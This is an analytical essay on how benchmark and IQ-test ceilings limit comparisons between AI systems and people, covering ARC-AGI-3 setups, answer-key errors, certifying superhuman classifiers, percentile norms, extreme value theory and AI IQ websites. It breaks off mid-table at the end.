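Scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, tested in September 2026, scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The results page lists the higher figure for that model, so GPT-6.2's 100% presumably comes from the adapted setup too. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. ARC Prize thinks a future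 AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. But human players remember what they were thinking a move ago without any special software, so the adapted setup seems closer to the conditions people played under. The standard score is better for comparing models because the setup is the same for every company.

A score of 100% does show that the system is far better than the average person at finishing games. An AI that misses even one level can't get full marks for that game, so the system must have completed every level of every game in the set. The typical participant failed more than half of the public games they tried.

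Raw action counts are much more informative about efficiency than the score. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, at maximum reasoning effort with the adapted setup, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. That run scored 98.6%, below the 99.9% from a run with less reasoning effort, so the scores alone don't show how few actions the model needed.

This is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra learned the games in fewer moves than a typical successful player. ARC Prize also records the fewest actions that any participant took on each level, and comparing the model with that record would help show whether it beat the best players too. The count covers only moves in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move without raising its count.

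Before any model came close to 100%, momom2 complained in the forum post *momom2's shortform* that the metric cannot measure superhuman performance and is little more than a yes-or-no test of matching the best human. The first claim is correct, but the second goes too far, because the baseline is now a median and partial scores such as 35% and 72% have separated models as they improved.

### Mistakes in the answer key

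Near the top of the scale, a system can outscore a more accurate one by repeating mistakes in the answer key. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A system that always gives the true answer scores 95%. Another system correctly answers 940 of the 950 questions the key has right and repeats 30 of the key's 50 mistakes. It scores 97%, although its true accuracy is at most 96%.

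Researchers found this problem in two of the most influential benchmarks. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, dominated image-recognition research in the 2010s. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contained an error, such as a wrong key, an unclear question or more than one right answer.

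MMLU's "expert-level" figure of 89.8% leaves about ten points above it, and flawed questions may account for more than half of them. A model that scores 93% may know nearly everything on the test. A model that scores 95% could know slightly more, or it could have learned some of the answer key's mistakes from copies of the questions online.

When the true answer is available somewhere, researchers can check the key against it and correct any errors. This is harder when the key is only the majority opinion of several people, as it is for questions about whether a film review is positive.

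### Certifying a model that beats its annotators

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) describes a way to show that a model is more accurate than the people who supplied the answers, without seeing the true answers. Xu, Walder and Xu put an upper limit on the people's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's, and they call the model superhuman if its lower limit is higher than the people's upper limit.

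The upper limit comes from how often people agree with each other. If two annotators are both right, they must have given the same answer. They therefore agree at least as often as they are both right. Now assume that one annotator being right never makes it less likely that another is right. Then, for two annotators whose true accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are right is at least p₁ × p₂, and

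p₁ × p₂ ≤ how often they agree

Averaging over all pairs of annotators gives a limit on their average accuracy:

average accuracy ≤ U = √(average agreement)

If people agree with each other on 81% of items, their average accuracy can't be above about 90%. It may well be lower, since two people can agree on a wrong answer.

U has two versions. The strict version includes each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%, so the limit is too loose when there are few annotators. The approximate version leaves out those self-comparisons. Its limit is tighter but is guaranteed to hold only if the annotators are equally accurate.

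The lower limit, L, is the model's ordinary benchmark score, which is how often it agrees with the answer key. On items where the key is right, the model's true accuracy equals its agreement with the key. Xu and colleagues assume that when the key is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true answer as any particular wrong one, including the key's. Its true accuracy on those items is therefore at least as high as its agreement with the key, so its overall true accuracy can't be lower than its score.

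The condition for certifying a model is L > U. Both quantities come from a limited number of test items, N, so Xu and colleagues also calculate how confident one can be in the result. They split the gap between L and U into two safety margins, t₁ for the people and t₂ for the model, chosen so that L − t₂ = √(U² + t₁). The confidence is then at least

1 − e^(−2N·t₁²) − e^(−2N·t₂²)

They applied this to three language tasks, using published results for models from 2015 to 2020. In two, a model judges the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. In the third, SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

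| Task | Items | U (approximate) | U (strict) | L for the best model | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2 classes | 1,821 | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 62% |
| Sentiment, 5 classes | 2,210 | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% | not certified |
| SNLI, 3 classes | 10,000 | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 99.99% |

The SNLI result looks close to certain because the confidence column uses the approximate limit. With the strict limit, the same calculation gives only about 70% confidence. The theory compares the model with the average annotator, so even a certified model might be less accurate than the best annotator or a panel of experts.

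The assumption about the annotators is fairly safe. People tend to find the same items easy, so when one is right, the others are more likely to be right too. Xu and colleagues checked this on tasks with known answers, asking ten online workers to pick the most common colour or shape in 100 computer-generated images. On shapes, a worker was right 54.2% of the time overall and 58.6% of the time when another worker was right.

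The assumption about the model is more doubtful. Xu and colleagues call it mild because even random guessing satisfies it. It held in their image tasks, where the weaker model was right on 58% of the shape images that the workers' combined answer got wrong. But their image models trained on computer-generated pictures, presumably with correct labels. Language models for sentiment and SNLI learned from labels that people wrote, so they could have picked up the habits that lead people to mislabel items. If the key were wrong on 10% of items, and on those items the model repeated the key's mistake half the time and gave the true answer 30% of the time, its score would be two points higher than its true accuracy. That is more than the 1.5 points by which the best SNLI model exceeds the strict limit.

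Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers, where possible, to check the assumptions. This is good advice, but the examiner must then find someone more reliable than the annotators. A few careful linguists might be enough for SNLI, but there may be nobody to ask about a question that the best specialists get wrong.

### Testing above level

When gifted children get full marks on the test for their own year, schools have long given them a harder one written for older pupils, a practice called above-level testing. Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, began giving the mathematics part of the SAT to unusually able 12- and 13-year-olds in the early 1970s. Two children who both get full marks on the test for their own year might score 450 and 700 on the SAT. The easier test has no questions hard enough to show the difference between them.

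The harder test also has its own norms. Because thousands of 17-year-olds have taken it, an examiner can say where a 12-year-old would rank among them. The child's score is far below the top of that group, so the ranking is informative again.

AI developers can do the same up to a point. GPQA, on which people with PhDs score 65% to 70%, is an above-level test. But Gemini 3 Pro already scores well above that, and developers have no older year group to move up to. They could recruit better specialists or give them more time, which would raise the human score for a while. Once the best people in the field have taken the test, even a harder test can't have human norms that distinguish between systems that score above those people.

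Harder questions are still useful without norms. If only one of two systems can solve them, that system is better at them, even if no person can solve them. Marking the answers is hard, because people who can write a reliable key become scarce at the same point as people who could supply norms. Some tests avoid this problem because a computer can check the answers, and others have no upper limit on difficulty.

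The ARC-AGI series can't become an above-level test without changing its purpose. Its second version was much harder than its first, taking people about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. But every task in the series has to be solvable by ordinary people, because the series exists to find what people can do and AI can't. Once a system can solve every such task, a harder test of the same kind would have to include tasks that the public fails.

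### A high ceiling and an unreliable floor

A system can score near the top of very hard tests and still sometimes fail at simple things. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is meant to measure this with questions that most people find easy. In one, the model counts the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it names the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

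The exam has 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in all. Each model answered every question six times. If it got c of the six right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model that is right five times out of six has an 83% success rate on a single try, but only a 33% chance of getting four out of four. Multiplying these chances across a family gives the probability that all 16 answers are right, four for each question.

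| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Here the ceiling depends on the scoring rule. All four models score at the top if one success in 16 is enough, but the same answers separate them by more than 70 points if all 16 must be right. Stricter scoring can therefore sometimes make a test that seems to have run out informative again, without harder questions.

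If every answer were independent, a model with a 97.8% success rate would get all 16 answers to a question right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 92.4% of the time because its failures were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall from a perfect all-16 score came from consistent failures like these, and half from questions that a model got right only some of the time.

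Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers. The most common were miscounting objects and misjudging positions or directions. Letting a model reason for longer helped a lot with text and symbols but hardly at all with pictures. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort added 42 points to its all-16 score on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but three points on vision questions.

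Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from a test panel had got it wrong, so these failure rates don't estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks. After an audit for ambiguous questions, faulty variants, wrong answers in the key and other problems, they also threw out 115 of the 251 families that had passed the human check.

Four people answered the original question in each family, and they were right 90.8% of the time. That figure is inflated because Kelly and colleagues had already dropped any question that fewer than three of the four got right. Before this filter and the audit, people's accuracy was 80.3%. The top five models score 96% to 98% on a single try, so they do better than the typical person on questions selected for being easy for people and hard for AI.

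It is unknown whether people are more reliable than the models. Each person answered only the original question, once, so there is no human figure to compare with the 92.4%. If people made independent slips at the observed rate, they would get all 16 answers right only about a fifth of the time. They might do much better, since someone who understood a question would probably understand its variants too. Supporting the claim that AI has a lower floor than people would require giving both the same 16-answer test.

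The exam also gives direct evidence against the Rasch model's assumption that questions keep the same order of difficulty for all test-takers. Before the questions were filtered for human success, people did worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%) and best on vision (84%). On the final questions, the models did best on mathematical and algorithmic questions (98%) and worst on vision (83%). The percentages come from different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A single ability estimate based on difficulties measured on people would wrongly predict that these models fail at logical deduction and succeed at counting mugs.

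## Percentiles beyond the people tested

A harder test can show that one very able test-taker is better than another, but not how rare either of them is among people if nobody in the comparison group did as well. Test publishers give such scores a rank anyway. An IQ of 180, for example, means that about one person in 20 million would do as well, and no publisher has tested anywhere near 20 million people. Publishers work out these ranks partly by counting a real sample and partly by assuming that scores follow a certain curve, and near the top the rank depends almost entirely on the assumed curve.

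### What a sample supports without a curve

Suppose a test-taker outscores all n people in a random sample. Let p be the share of the whole population who would score at least as high. The chance that the sample happens to contain none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

This is the same calculation as the one for a perfect score, with people in place of questions.

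The WISC-V, the 2014 edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, has a normative sample of 2,200 children aged 6 to 16. If an AI outscores all of them, then with 95% confidence at most 0.136% of children that age, or about 1 in 735, would score as high. That rarity corresponds to an IQ of 145, so the result supports a rank of 145 or better, but not 150.

Even 145 is too high a limit, because an IQ compares a child with others of the same age. The sample has about 200 children for each year of age, which lowers the limit to 1 in 67, or IQ 133. The WISC-V's tables use even narrower age bands of four months, with only about 67 children in each.

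| People outscored | At most this many score as high | IQ with that rarity |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 1 in 23 | 126 |
| 200 | 1 in 67 | 133 |
| 2,200 | 1 in 735 | 145 |
| 95,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 160 |
| 62 million | 1 in 21 million | 180 |

The last row needs more children than the United States has between the ages of 6 and 16, which is roughly 45 million.

These limits depend on random sampling, which test developers rarely achieve, but not on how ability is distributed. The normal curve is used only to convert a rarity into an IQ.

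When test developers work only from ranks, the number of people tested limits the highest score they can give. The usual method of converting ranks into IQs, called area transformation in *Continuous Norming Approaches* (Urban, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024), puts the best of 200 children at the 99.75th percentile, an IQ of 142. That child gets 142 whether they solved one more problem than the runner-up or twenty more.

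To give percentiles above the highest-scoring child, a developer has to fit a curve to the scores and extrapolate. Many developers now fit one model to all ages at once, so that eight-year-olds' scores help estimate the norms for nine-year-olds. This makes norms more precise in the middle of the range, but it adds no children at the top. The simplest version assumes that scores follow a normal curve at each age, with the same spread at every age. Voncken, Kneib and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Gaussian distributional regression models for more efficient norm estimation*, say that psychological tests rarely meet these assumptions. Urban and colleagues found 151 studies that used this version, and only 73 had tested its assumptions.

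### The WISC-V extended norms

In 2019 Pearson, the WISC-V's publisher, issued tables of extended norms that raise the highest possible composite score to 210. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville et al., 2019) explains that the National Association for Gifted Children had asked for them. The ordinary tables give the same score to some very different performances. In a subtest called Similarities, children explain how two things are alike, and the highest possible raw score is 46. A child who has just turned six gets the top scaled score of 19 for a raw score of either 29 or 46. The extended table gives 19 for a raw score of 29 and 28 for a raw score of 46.

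Scaled scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so the old maximum of 19 is three standard deviations above the mean and the new maximum of 28 is six. On a normal curve, about one child in a billion would score as high as 28.

Composite scores combine several subtests, and they can be even more extreme than their parts, because it is rarer to be exceptional at everything than at one thing. If k subtests each correlate with one another at r, the composite's distance from the mean is

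z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

The full-scale IQ uses seven subtests. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5, a round number, a child who is three standard deviations above the mean on all seven is 21 / √28 = 3.97 standard deviations above the mean on the composite, an IQ of 160. A child who scores 28 on all seven would be 7.94 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 219, which is a little above where the tables stop. This assumes that subtests correlate the same way in one-in-a-billion children as in ordinary children, which nobody can check.

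Raiford and colleagues say that these tables are rarely needed. Only 16 of the 2,200 children in the normative sample had any composite of 150 or more. A single composite should reach 150 in about one child in 2,330, but the count is higher because the report lists 14 composites and a child needed only one. They also say that the tables are most useful for younger children, since older ones run out of questions. A perfect raw score on the Figure Weights subtest earns a scaled score of 25 just after a child's sixth birthday, but only 21 at eleven years and eight months.

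To validate the norms, psychologists from the association supplied results for 108 highly gifted children. Their average full-scale IQ was 134.9 on the ordinary norms and 136.3 on the extended ones, and the highest score rose from 156 to 162. About 43% of the children got a higher full-scale score on the extended norms. Raiford and colleagues conclude that the new norms distinguish better among highly gifted children.

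This is weak evidence. Replacing a single top score with ten was bound to spread out the children who had reached it, whether or not the new scores were right. A useful test would check whether a child with an extended score of 170 does better than one with 155 on something else, such as the SAT taken early. Instead, the report cites experts from the association, which had requested the norms, who confirmed that the scores were as expected. Two of the five authors work at the Gifted Development Center, a Denver organisation that assesses gifted children.

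One result in the sample also fits the normal curve poorly. The highest Verbal Comprehension score was 155 on the ordinary norms and 180 on the extended ones. On that curve, one child in 20 million would score 180, so the United States would have about two such children between 6 and 16, yet this group of 108 included one. The better explanation seems to be that scores of 180 are a good deal more common than the curve implies, although the curve could still be right, since specialists in giftedness see a very unusual selection of children.

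The tables also turn small differences in performance into large differences in rarity. For a child who has just turned six, 37, 38 and 39 points on Similarities convert to scaled scores of 23, 24 and 25. On the normal curve, those scores correspond to rarities of 1 in 136,000, 1 in 650,000 and 1 in 3.5 million. A slightly more generous marker who gave 39 points instead of 37 could therefore make the same child look 26 times as rare.

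The extended norms can still be useful. A six-year-old with 39 points did better than one with 31, and a school might want to know that when choosing what to teach them. But the raw scores already contain that information. The extended tables add a claim about how rare each score is, which is their least supported part.

### How much depends on the curve

A norm table takes its standard deviation from a sample, so it can be slightly off. In a sample of 200 people, the margin of error on a standard deviation of 15 is about 1.5 points. If the true standard deviation is 16 on the table's scale, a score of 180 is 80 / 16 = 5 standard deviations above the mean, while the table implies 5.33. About 1 in 3.5 million people would then score that high, rather than 1 in 21 million.

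The shape of the curve matters even more. If 98% of people came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 14.7 and the other 2% from one with a standard deviation of 25, both with a mean of 100, the whole population would still have a standard deviation of almost exactly 15.

| IQ on the norm table | Normal, SD 15 | Normal, SD 16 | Mixture, SD 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 44 |
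| 145 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 410 | 1 in 560 |
| 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 5,400 |
| 180 | 1 in 21 million | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 73,000 |
| 200 | 1 in 76 billion | 1 in 4.9 billion | 1 in 1.6 million |

The mixture and the ordinary normal curve are indistinguishable at 130. A test developer could not tell them apart at 145 either, because in a sample of 2,200 the normal curve predicts three people at or above that score and the mixture predicts four. At 180, however, their predictions differ by a factor of nearly 300.

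Some evidence suggests that real scores have a heavier tail than the normal curve. Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist, wrote in 1980 that IQs fit the curve well between about 60 and 150 but that there is a real excess above 150. *Lost*, a 1989 conference talk by Silverman, quotes the passage. Jensen added that the excess generally can't be detected in samples of fewer than two or three thousand people, which is about the size of the WISC-V's sample.

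Attempts to count the people in the tail have been hard to interpret. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman searched a school population of 168,000 in California for children with IQs of 140 or more, and found 649. In *Possible Sampling Bias in Genetic Studies of Genius*, Keating (1975) calculated that the normal curve predicts 1,042 such children if the standard deviation is 16, but 267 if it is 13.5, the value that the documentation for Terman's own test seems to imply. Terman therefore found far too few or far too many, depending on a difference of 2.5 points in the standard deviation, even though 140 isn't very far into the tail.

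The children Terman found also had an average IQ of 151, whereas a normal curve with a standard deviation of 16 predicts an average of 145 for everyone above 140. Terman took the surplus of very high scores as a sign that intelligence might not follow the normal curve. Keating thinks it more likely that the search missed many children between 140 and 150, who would have stood out less at school, but the scores are consistent with either explanation.

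Silverman's own counts look more dramatic, but they rely on an old edition of the Stanford-Binet test, Form L-M, whose IQs were not based on percentiles. Over ten years, the Denver centre found more than 115 children with IQs above 168 on this test, while the normal curve predicts fewer than six in all of Colorado's schools. Form L-M scores descend from the original "ratio IQ", which divides a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplies by 100. A five-year-old who performs like a typical eight-year-old has a ratio IQ of 160, no matter how many other five-year-olds can do the same.

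In *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities*, a bulletin from the publisher of the test's fifth edition, Ruf (2003) argues that many people in gifted education had confused the two kinds of score. A few people in the new edition's sample had scored above 200 on Form L-M, but none of them scored above 148 on the new test. Silverman's 115 children were no doubt very able, but we can learn little from the count about the tail of a percentile-based scale.

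### Measurement error at the top

People who get an extreme score have usually had some luck as well as ability, so they tend to score lower when they take another test. This is regression to the mean. A test's reliability, r, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If scores and errors both follow normal curves, the best estimate of someone's true score is

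100 + r × (observed score − 100)

On a test with a high reliability of 0.95, an observed score of 180 suggests a true score of 176, give or take about six points. The chance that the true score is 180 or more is 11%.

Reliability is an average over the whole population, though, and tests are less precise near their maximum score, where people want to make fine distinctions. On the 60-problem test from earlier sections, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.26 logits for someone who gets half the problems right and 1.0 for someone who gets 59.

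Ruf lists 23 gifted people who took the new Stanford-Binet, most of whom also had an old Form L-M score. Six had scored 176 or more on the old test, and they averaged 134 on the new one. The change of scale explains much of that drop, but not the changes in rank order. One person went from 181 to 126, and another from 138 to 142. At this level, a single test evidently doesn't rank people very reliably.

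The formula pulls a person's score towards 100 because that person is drawn from a population that averages 100. An AI system is not drawn from that population, so the formula should be applied to its scores with care. However, if a developer reports the best of twenty runs, the next run will probably fall back towards the average of those twenty.

### What extreme value theory can repair

Hydrologists face a similar problem when they have 80 years of river levels and want to know the height of a once-in-500-years flood. They use extreme value theory, which replaces an assumption about the whole distribution with a weaker one about its tail. Above a high enough threshold u, the tails of most common distributions come close to a single family of curves:

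P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ (xi) sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and each extra point makes a score rarer by the same factor. If ξ is negative, there is a highest possible value.

Applied to a sample like the WISC-V's, it would work roughly like this. About 105 of 2,200 children should score above 125, by 6.2 points on average. With 105 scores, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so an estimate of zero would be compatible with anything from −0.2 to 0.2. The rarity of a score of 180 is then:

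| Shape ξ | Share scoring above 180 |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | nobody (the maximum is 162) |
| 0 | 1 in 149,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 7,200 |

The normal curve's estimate of 1 in 21 million also falls inside this range. Extreme value theory doesn't narrow the range, but unlike the normal curve, it shows how uncertain any estimate for a score of 180 is with only 2,200 children. With a few hundred thousand children, it could give a usable estimate for scores somewhat above the highest in the sample.

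Test scores also have no natural unit, unlike flood heights, which are measured in metres, and more data would not solve this. If someone analyses raw scores, the tail has to end at the maximum number of points the test allows. If they analyse IQs, the tail is normal because the norming procedure fits the scores to a normal distribution. Extreme value theory is much better suited to measurements such as sprint times, which have a natural unit.

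### Ranks that nobody alive can hold

About eight billion people are alive. On the normal curve, 1 in 8 billion is 6.33 standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of 195. A higher IQ can't correspond to anyone's rank among living people. The limit is lower for children because only about 45 million children in the world fall in any four-month age band, and 1 in 45 million corresponds to an IQ of about 182.

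The WISC-V's maximum score of 210 corresponds to 1 person in 9 trillion, and 9 trillion is more than a thousand times the world's population. The fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet has an "extended IQ" that goes up to 225, or 1 person in 25 quadrillion. Ruf calls it experimental and warns clinicians not to "hold their breath" waiting for someone above 160. Such scores could still be shorthand for a particular performance if someone says what the performance was.

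Mistakes about the far tail are easy to make because nobody can check the figures by counting people. The normal curve predicts about 9,200 Americans with IQs above 160, but Ruf says it predicts about 933. On a scale with a standard deviation of 16, the curve gives the rarity of an IQ of 180 as one in 3.5 million, while Silverman gives it as one in a million.

Some hobbyists have written tests for this range. The best known is probably the Mega Test, which Ronald Hoeflin published in the magazine *Omni* in 1985. Readers answered its 48 very hard questions at home with no time limit, and one high-IQ society used the test to find people at the one-in-a-million level. Supporting that rank directly would take three million randomly chosen people. Hoeflin had a few thousand volunteers, and he set the norms largely by linking their results to scores they reported from other tests. Those tests had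 much lower ceilings, so the one-in-a-million mark was again an extrapolation. The questions may well have been good at separating clever puzzle-solvers from even cleverer ones, but that doesn't establish how rare their scores were in the general population.

### Whether 150 to 200 is as far as 100 to 150

The numbers so far have been ranks, but people who write about extreme ability often want them to measure distances as well. For example, one claim associated with Julian Stanley, the psychologist who gave the SAT to 12-year-olds, is that an IQ of 200 is as far from 150 as 150 is from 100.

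Five-year-olds with ratio IQs of 100, 150 and 200 have mental ages of 5, 7½ and 10, so the steps between them are equal in years. But children improve faster when they are younger, so a year of mental growth is not a fixed amount of ability. The Stanford-Binet's fifth edition reports scores on a Rasch scale, where a gain of ten points roughly triples the odds of answering a given question correctly. In Ruf's table, the average five-year-old scores 470 on that scale and the average ten-year-old 500, and a child of 7½ would score about 489. The step from a ratio IQ of 100 to 150 is therefore about 19 points, and the step from 150 to 200 is about 11.

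The claim has even less support for modern IQs, because they come from percentiles, which depend only on order. Suppose we could measure everyone's ability directly as a positive number, and then cubed each number. The gaps between people would change greatly, but everyone would keep the same rank, and therefore the same percentile and IQ. IQs therefore can't show that two gaps in ability are equal.

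The usual argument that ability is normally distributed gives good reason to expect something close to a normal curve in the middle of the range, but not far out in the tails. It holds that ability is the sum of many small genetic and environmental influences, and that such sums tend to follow a normal curve. On this view, norming recovers the natural scale of ability, and standard deviations are real units. But the argument relies on the central limit theorem, whose approximations are worst far out in the tails. The theorem also requires the influences to add together. If they multiply one another, the natural scale is skewed.

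The sceptics seem right about percentile-based scores, but that doesn't make distances in ability meaningless. The Rasch scale bases distances on how the odds of success change from one question to another, and Elo ratings base them on how often one player beats another. Neither method requires knowing how many people are at each level.

### Superintelligence as a multiple of the human range

Some definitions of superintelligence depend on these distances. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a small research group's forecast of how fast AI will improve. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, on nearly every kind of mental work. It applies the same rule to a narrower milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, using only AI research as the task and the staff of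 a leading AI company as the human group.

The forecasters explain in a footnote how they measure the gap for researchers:

1. Imagine drawing endlessly many people from whatever process produced the real group of researchers, for instance by sampling parallel Earths.
2. Find the AI's percentile in that imaginary population.
3. Use the normal curve to turn the percentile into a number of standard deviations, s.
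4. The AI qualifies when s(AI) − s(best human) = 2 × (s(best human) − s(median human)).

The imaginary population can be larger than eight billion, so an AI can have a percentile even if it outperforms everyone alive. Since the median is at zero, step 4 sets the threshold at three times the best human's distance from the median. That distance depends on how many people the best human outscored.

| The best researcher is one in | Standard deviations above the median | Bar for the AI | Rarity of a human that good |
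|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.33 | 6.98 | 1 in 680 billion |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 9.27 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 11.16 | 1 in 3 × 10²⁸ |

In the middle row, someone would have to search about 10¹⁷ parallel Earths, each with a thousand researchers, to find one human who meets the bar. A company could also raise the bar by hiring more people, without any change to the AI.

The AI Futures Project dealt with this problem in its definition of ASI, where "the median professional" means the median if everyone who took the SAT had been trained for the job. This gives the group the same size and quality for every profession, but it compares the AI with a workforce that doesn't exist.

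A harder problem is that no one can observe such a percentile. By the formula at the start of this section, a real sample of a thousand researchers supports a rank of only about 1 in 330. To place an AI 9.27 standard deviations above the median, someone has to start from its performance and assume how much performance grows with each standard deviation, so the percentile adds no information beyond that performance and that assumption.

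The forecasters do make such an assumption for "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and learning from experiments. In their model, the value of a researcher's experiments rises by a constant factor with each standard deviation of taste near the human range. In August 2026 one forecaster at the AI Futures Project raised the estimated ratio between the best and the median researcher from 3.7 to 4. If an AI were two more gaps of that size above the best human, its experiments would be worth 16 times as much (4 × 4) as that person's, before allowing for any limits on how good taste can get.

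If value instead rises by a constant amount per standard deviation, the median researcher's experiments are worth 1, the best researcher's are worth 4 and the AI's are worth 10, only 2.5 times as much as the best researcher's. The rank and the number of standard deviations are the same in both cases. This is the same dispute as the one over 150 and 200, but here it determines whether "superintelligent" means somewhat better than the best researcher or more than ten times better.

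A definition can avoid the issue by stating the factor directly, or by saying what people would do with the system. The same forecasters do the latter for an earlier milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That choice would be hard to test cleanly, but the definition doesn't require knowing how rare such a researcher would be among people.

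## IQ scores for AI systems

Assigning an IQ to an AI system means placing it in a human population it doesn't belong to. People do this in three ways. They give the system an IQ test and score it as if it were a person, they convert its scores on AI benchmarks into an IQ, or they count how few people can match one of its achievements and look up the IQ that is equally rare.

### A human test and its norm table

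The American journalist Maxim Lott runs TrackingAI, a website that gives more than 30 AI models the Mensa Norway test every week. The test has 35 visual pattern puzzles, and people have 25 minutes to complete it. Lott averages each model's last seven runs. According to 网易's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), a Chinese news article from September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had answered all 35 correctly in all seven runs. TrackingAI reports that as an IQ of 151.

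A person who takes the test can't get more than 145. Lott extends the scale beyond that, and the scores in press reports fit a straight line:

IQ = 46 + 3 × number correct

Six correct answers give an IQ score of 64, while 34 give 148 and 35 give 151. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, OpenAI's o1 got 25 right in September 2024, which converts to a score of 121.

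On the normal curve, about 1 person in 740 scores 145 or more, 1 in 1,460 scores 148 or more, and 1 in 3,000 scores 151 or more. Solving each of the last two puzzles roughly halves the number of people who could supposedly do as well, although the human scale does not extend to either score. Journalists still use such scores to rank models against people. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* placed GPT-5.4 Pro above 99.96% of people.

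The scale also fails for low scores. A program that guesses at random would get about six answers right, which corresponds to an IQ of 64.

Some models are given a written description of each puzzle instead of the picture. Whoever writes the description has already decided which features of the picture matter, which is part of what people taking the test have to do themselves. The seven perfect runs also repeat the same 35 questions, so they show that the two models are consistent, but not that they could solve 245 different puzzles.

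### Converting benchmark scores

AI IQ is a website by Ryan Shea, an engineer and investor, that gives IQs to more than 50 models without using an IQ test. VentureBeat described its method in May 2026:

1. Take a model's scores on 12 AI benchmarks, sorted into abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning.
2. Turn each score into an IQ with a "hand-calibrated" curve. Benchmarks that are easier, or that models may have seen in training, have a lower maximum.
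3. Average the four groups: IQ = ¼ (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic). Missing results pull the score down.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came top with about 136. GPT-4 Turbo, from October 2023, had about 75.

Step 2 is the weak point because AI IQ's curves are based on Shea's judgment of how hard each benchmark is, whereas a norm table is based on the scores of a sample of people. Human data would not help much on the hardest benchmarks. Most people with an IQ of 100 would score about zero on FrontierMath, a set of very advanced mathematics problems, and so would most people with an IQ of 130. The site shows the shape of each curve but hasn't published the exact formulas.

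The results look odd when compared with people's. An IQ of 75 is at the 5th percentile, and very few people at that level could pass the bar exam. Yet GPT-4, an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo, had already outscored about 62% of first-time candidates on that exam.

Even if every curve were right, the average in step 3 would not be an IQ. A person who scores 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in each of the four areas has an IQ of 136 in each. If the areas correlate at 0.5, the formula for composites from the previous section puts that person 4 × 2.4 / √10 = 3.04 standard deviations above the mean overall, an IQ of 146 rather than the average of 136.

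AI IQ is more useful for comparing models with each other. A model that beats another on every benchmark will rank higher whatever curves Shea chooses, as long as neither has reached a curve's maximum. But the 60-point gain in 30 months shown on the site's chart depends entirely on the curves.

### Counting rarity: a "math IQ" of 177

Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, a blog post from August 2026, avoids both norm tables and hand-drawn curves. It starts from an achievement, counts the Americans who manage it each year, and divides by the 4.1 million people born in the country in a year. If the resulting share is p, then

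IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the population into standard deviations on the normal curve. The post applies this to mathematics contests for school pupils. The AIME is an invitation-only American exam, and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the world championship, with a maximum score of 42.

| Achievement | First AI to reach it | Americans per year | Rarity | "Math-IQ equivalent" |
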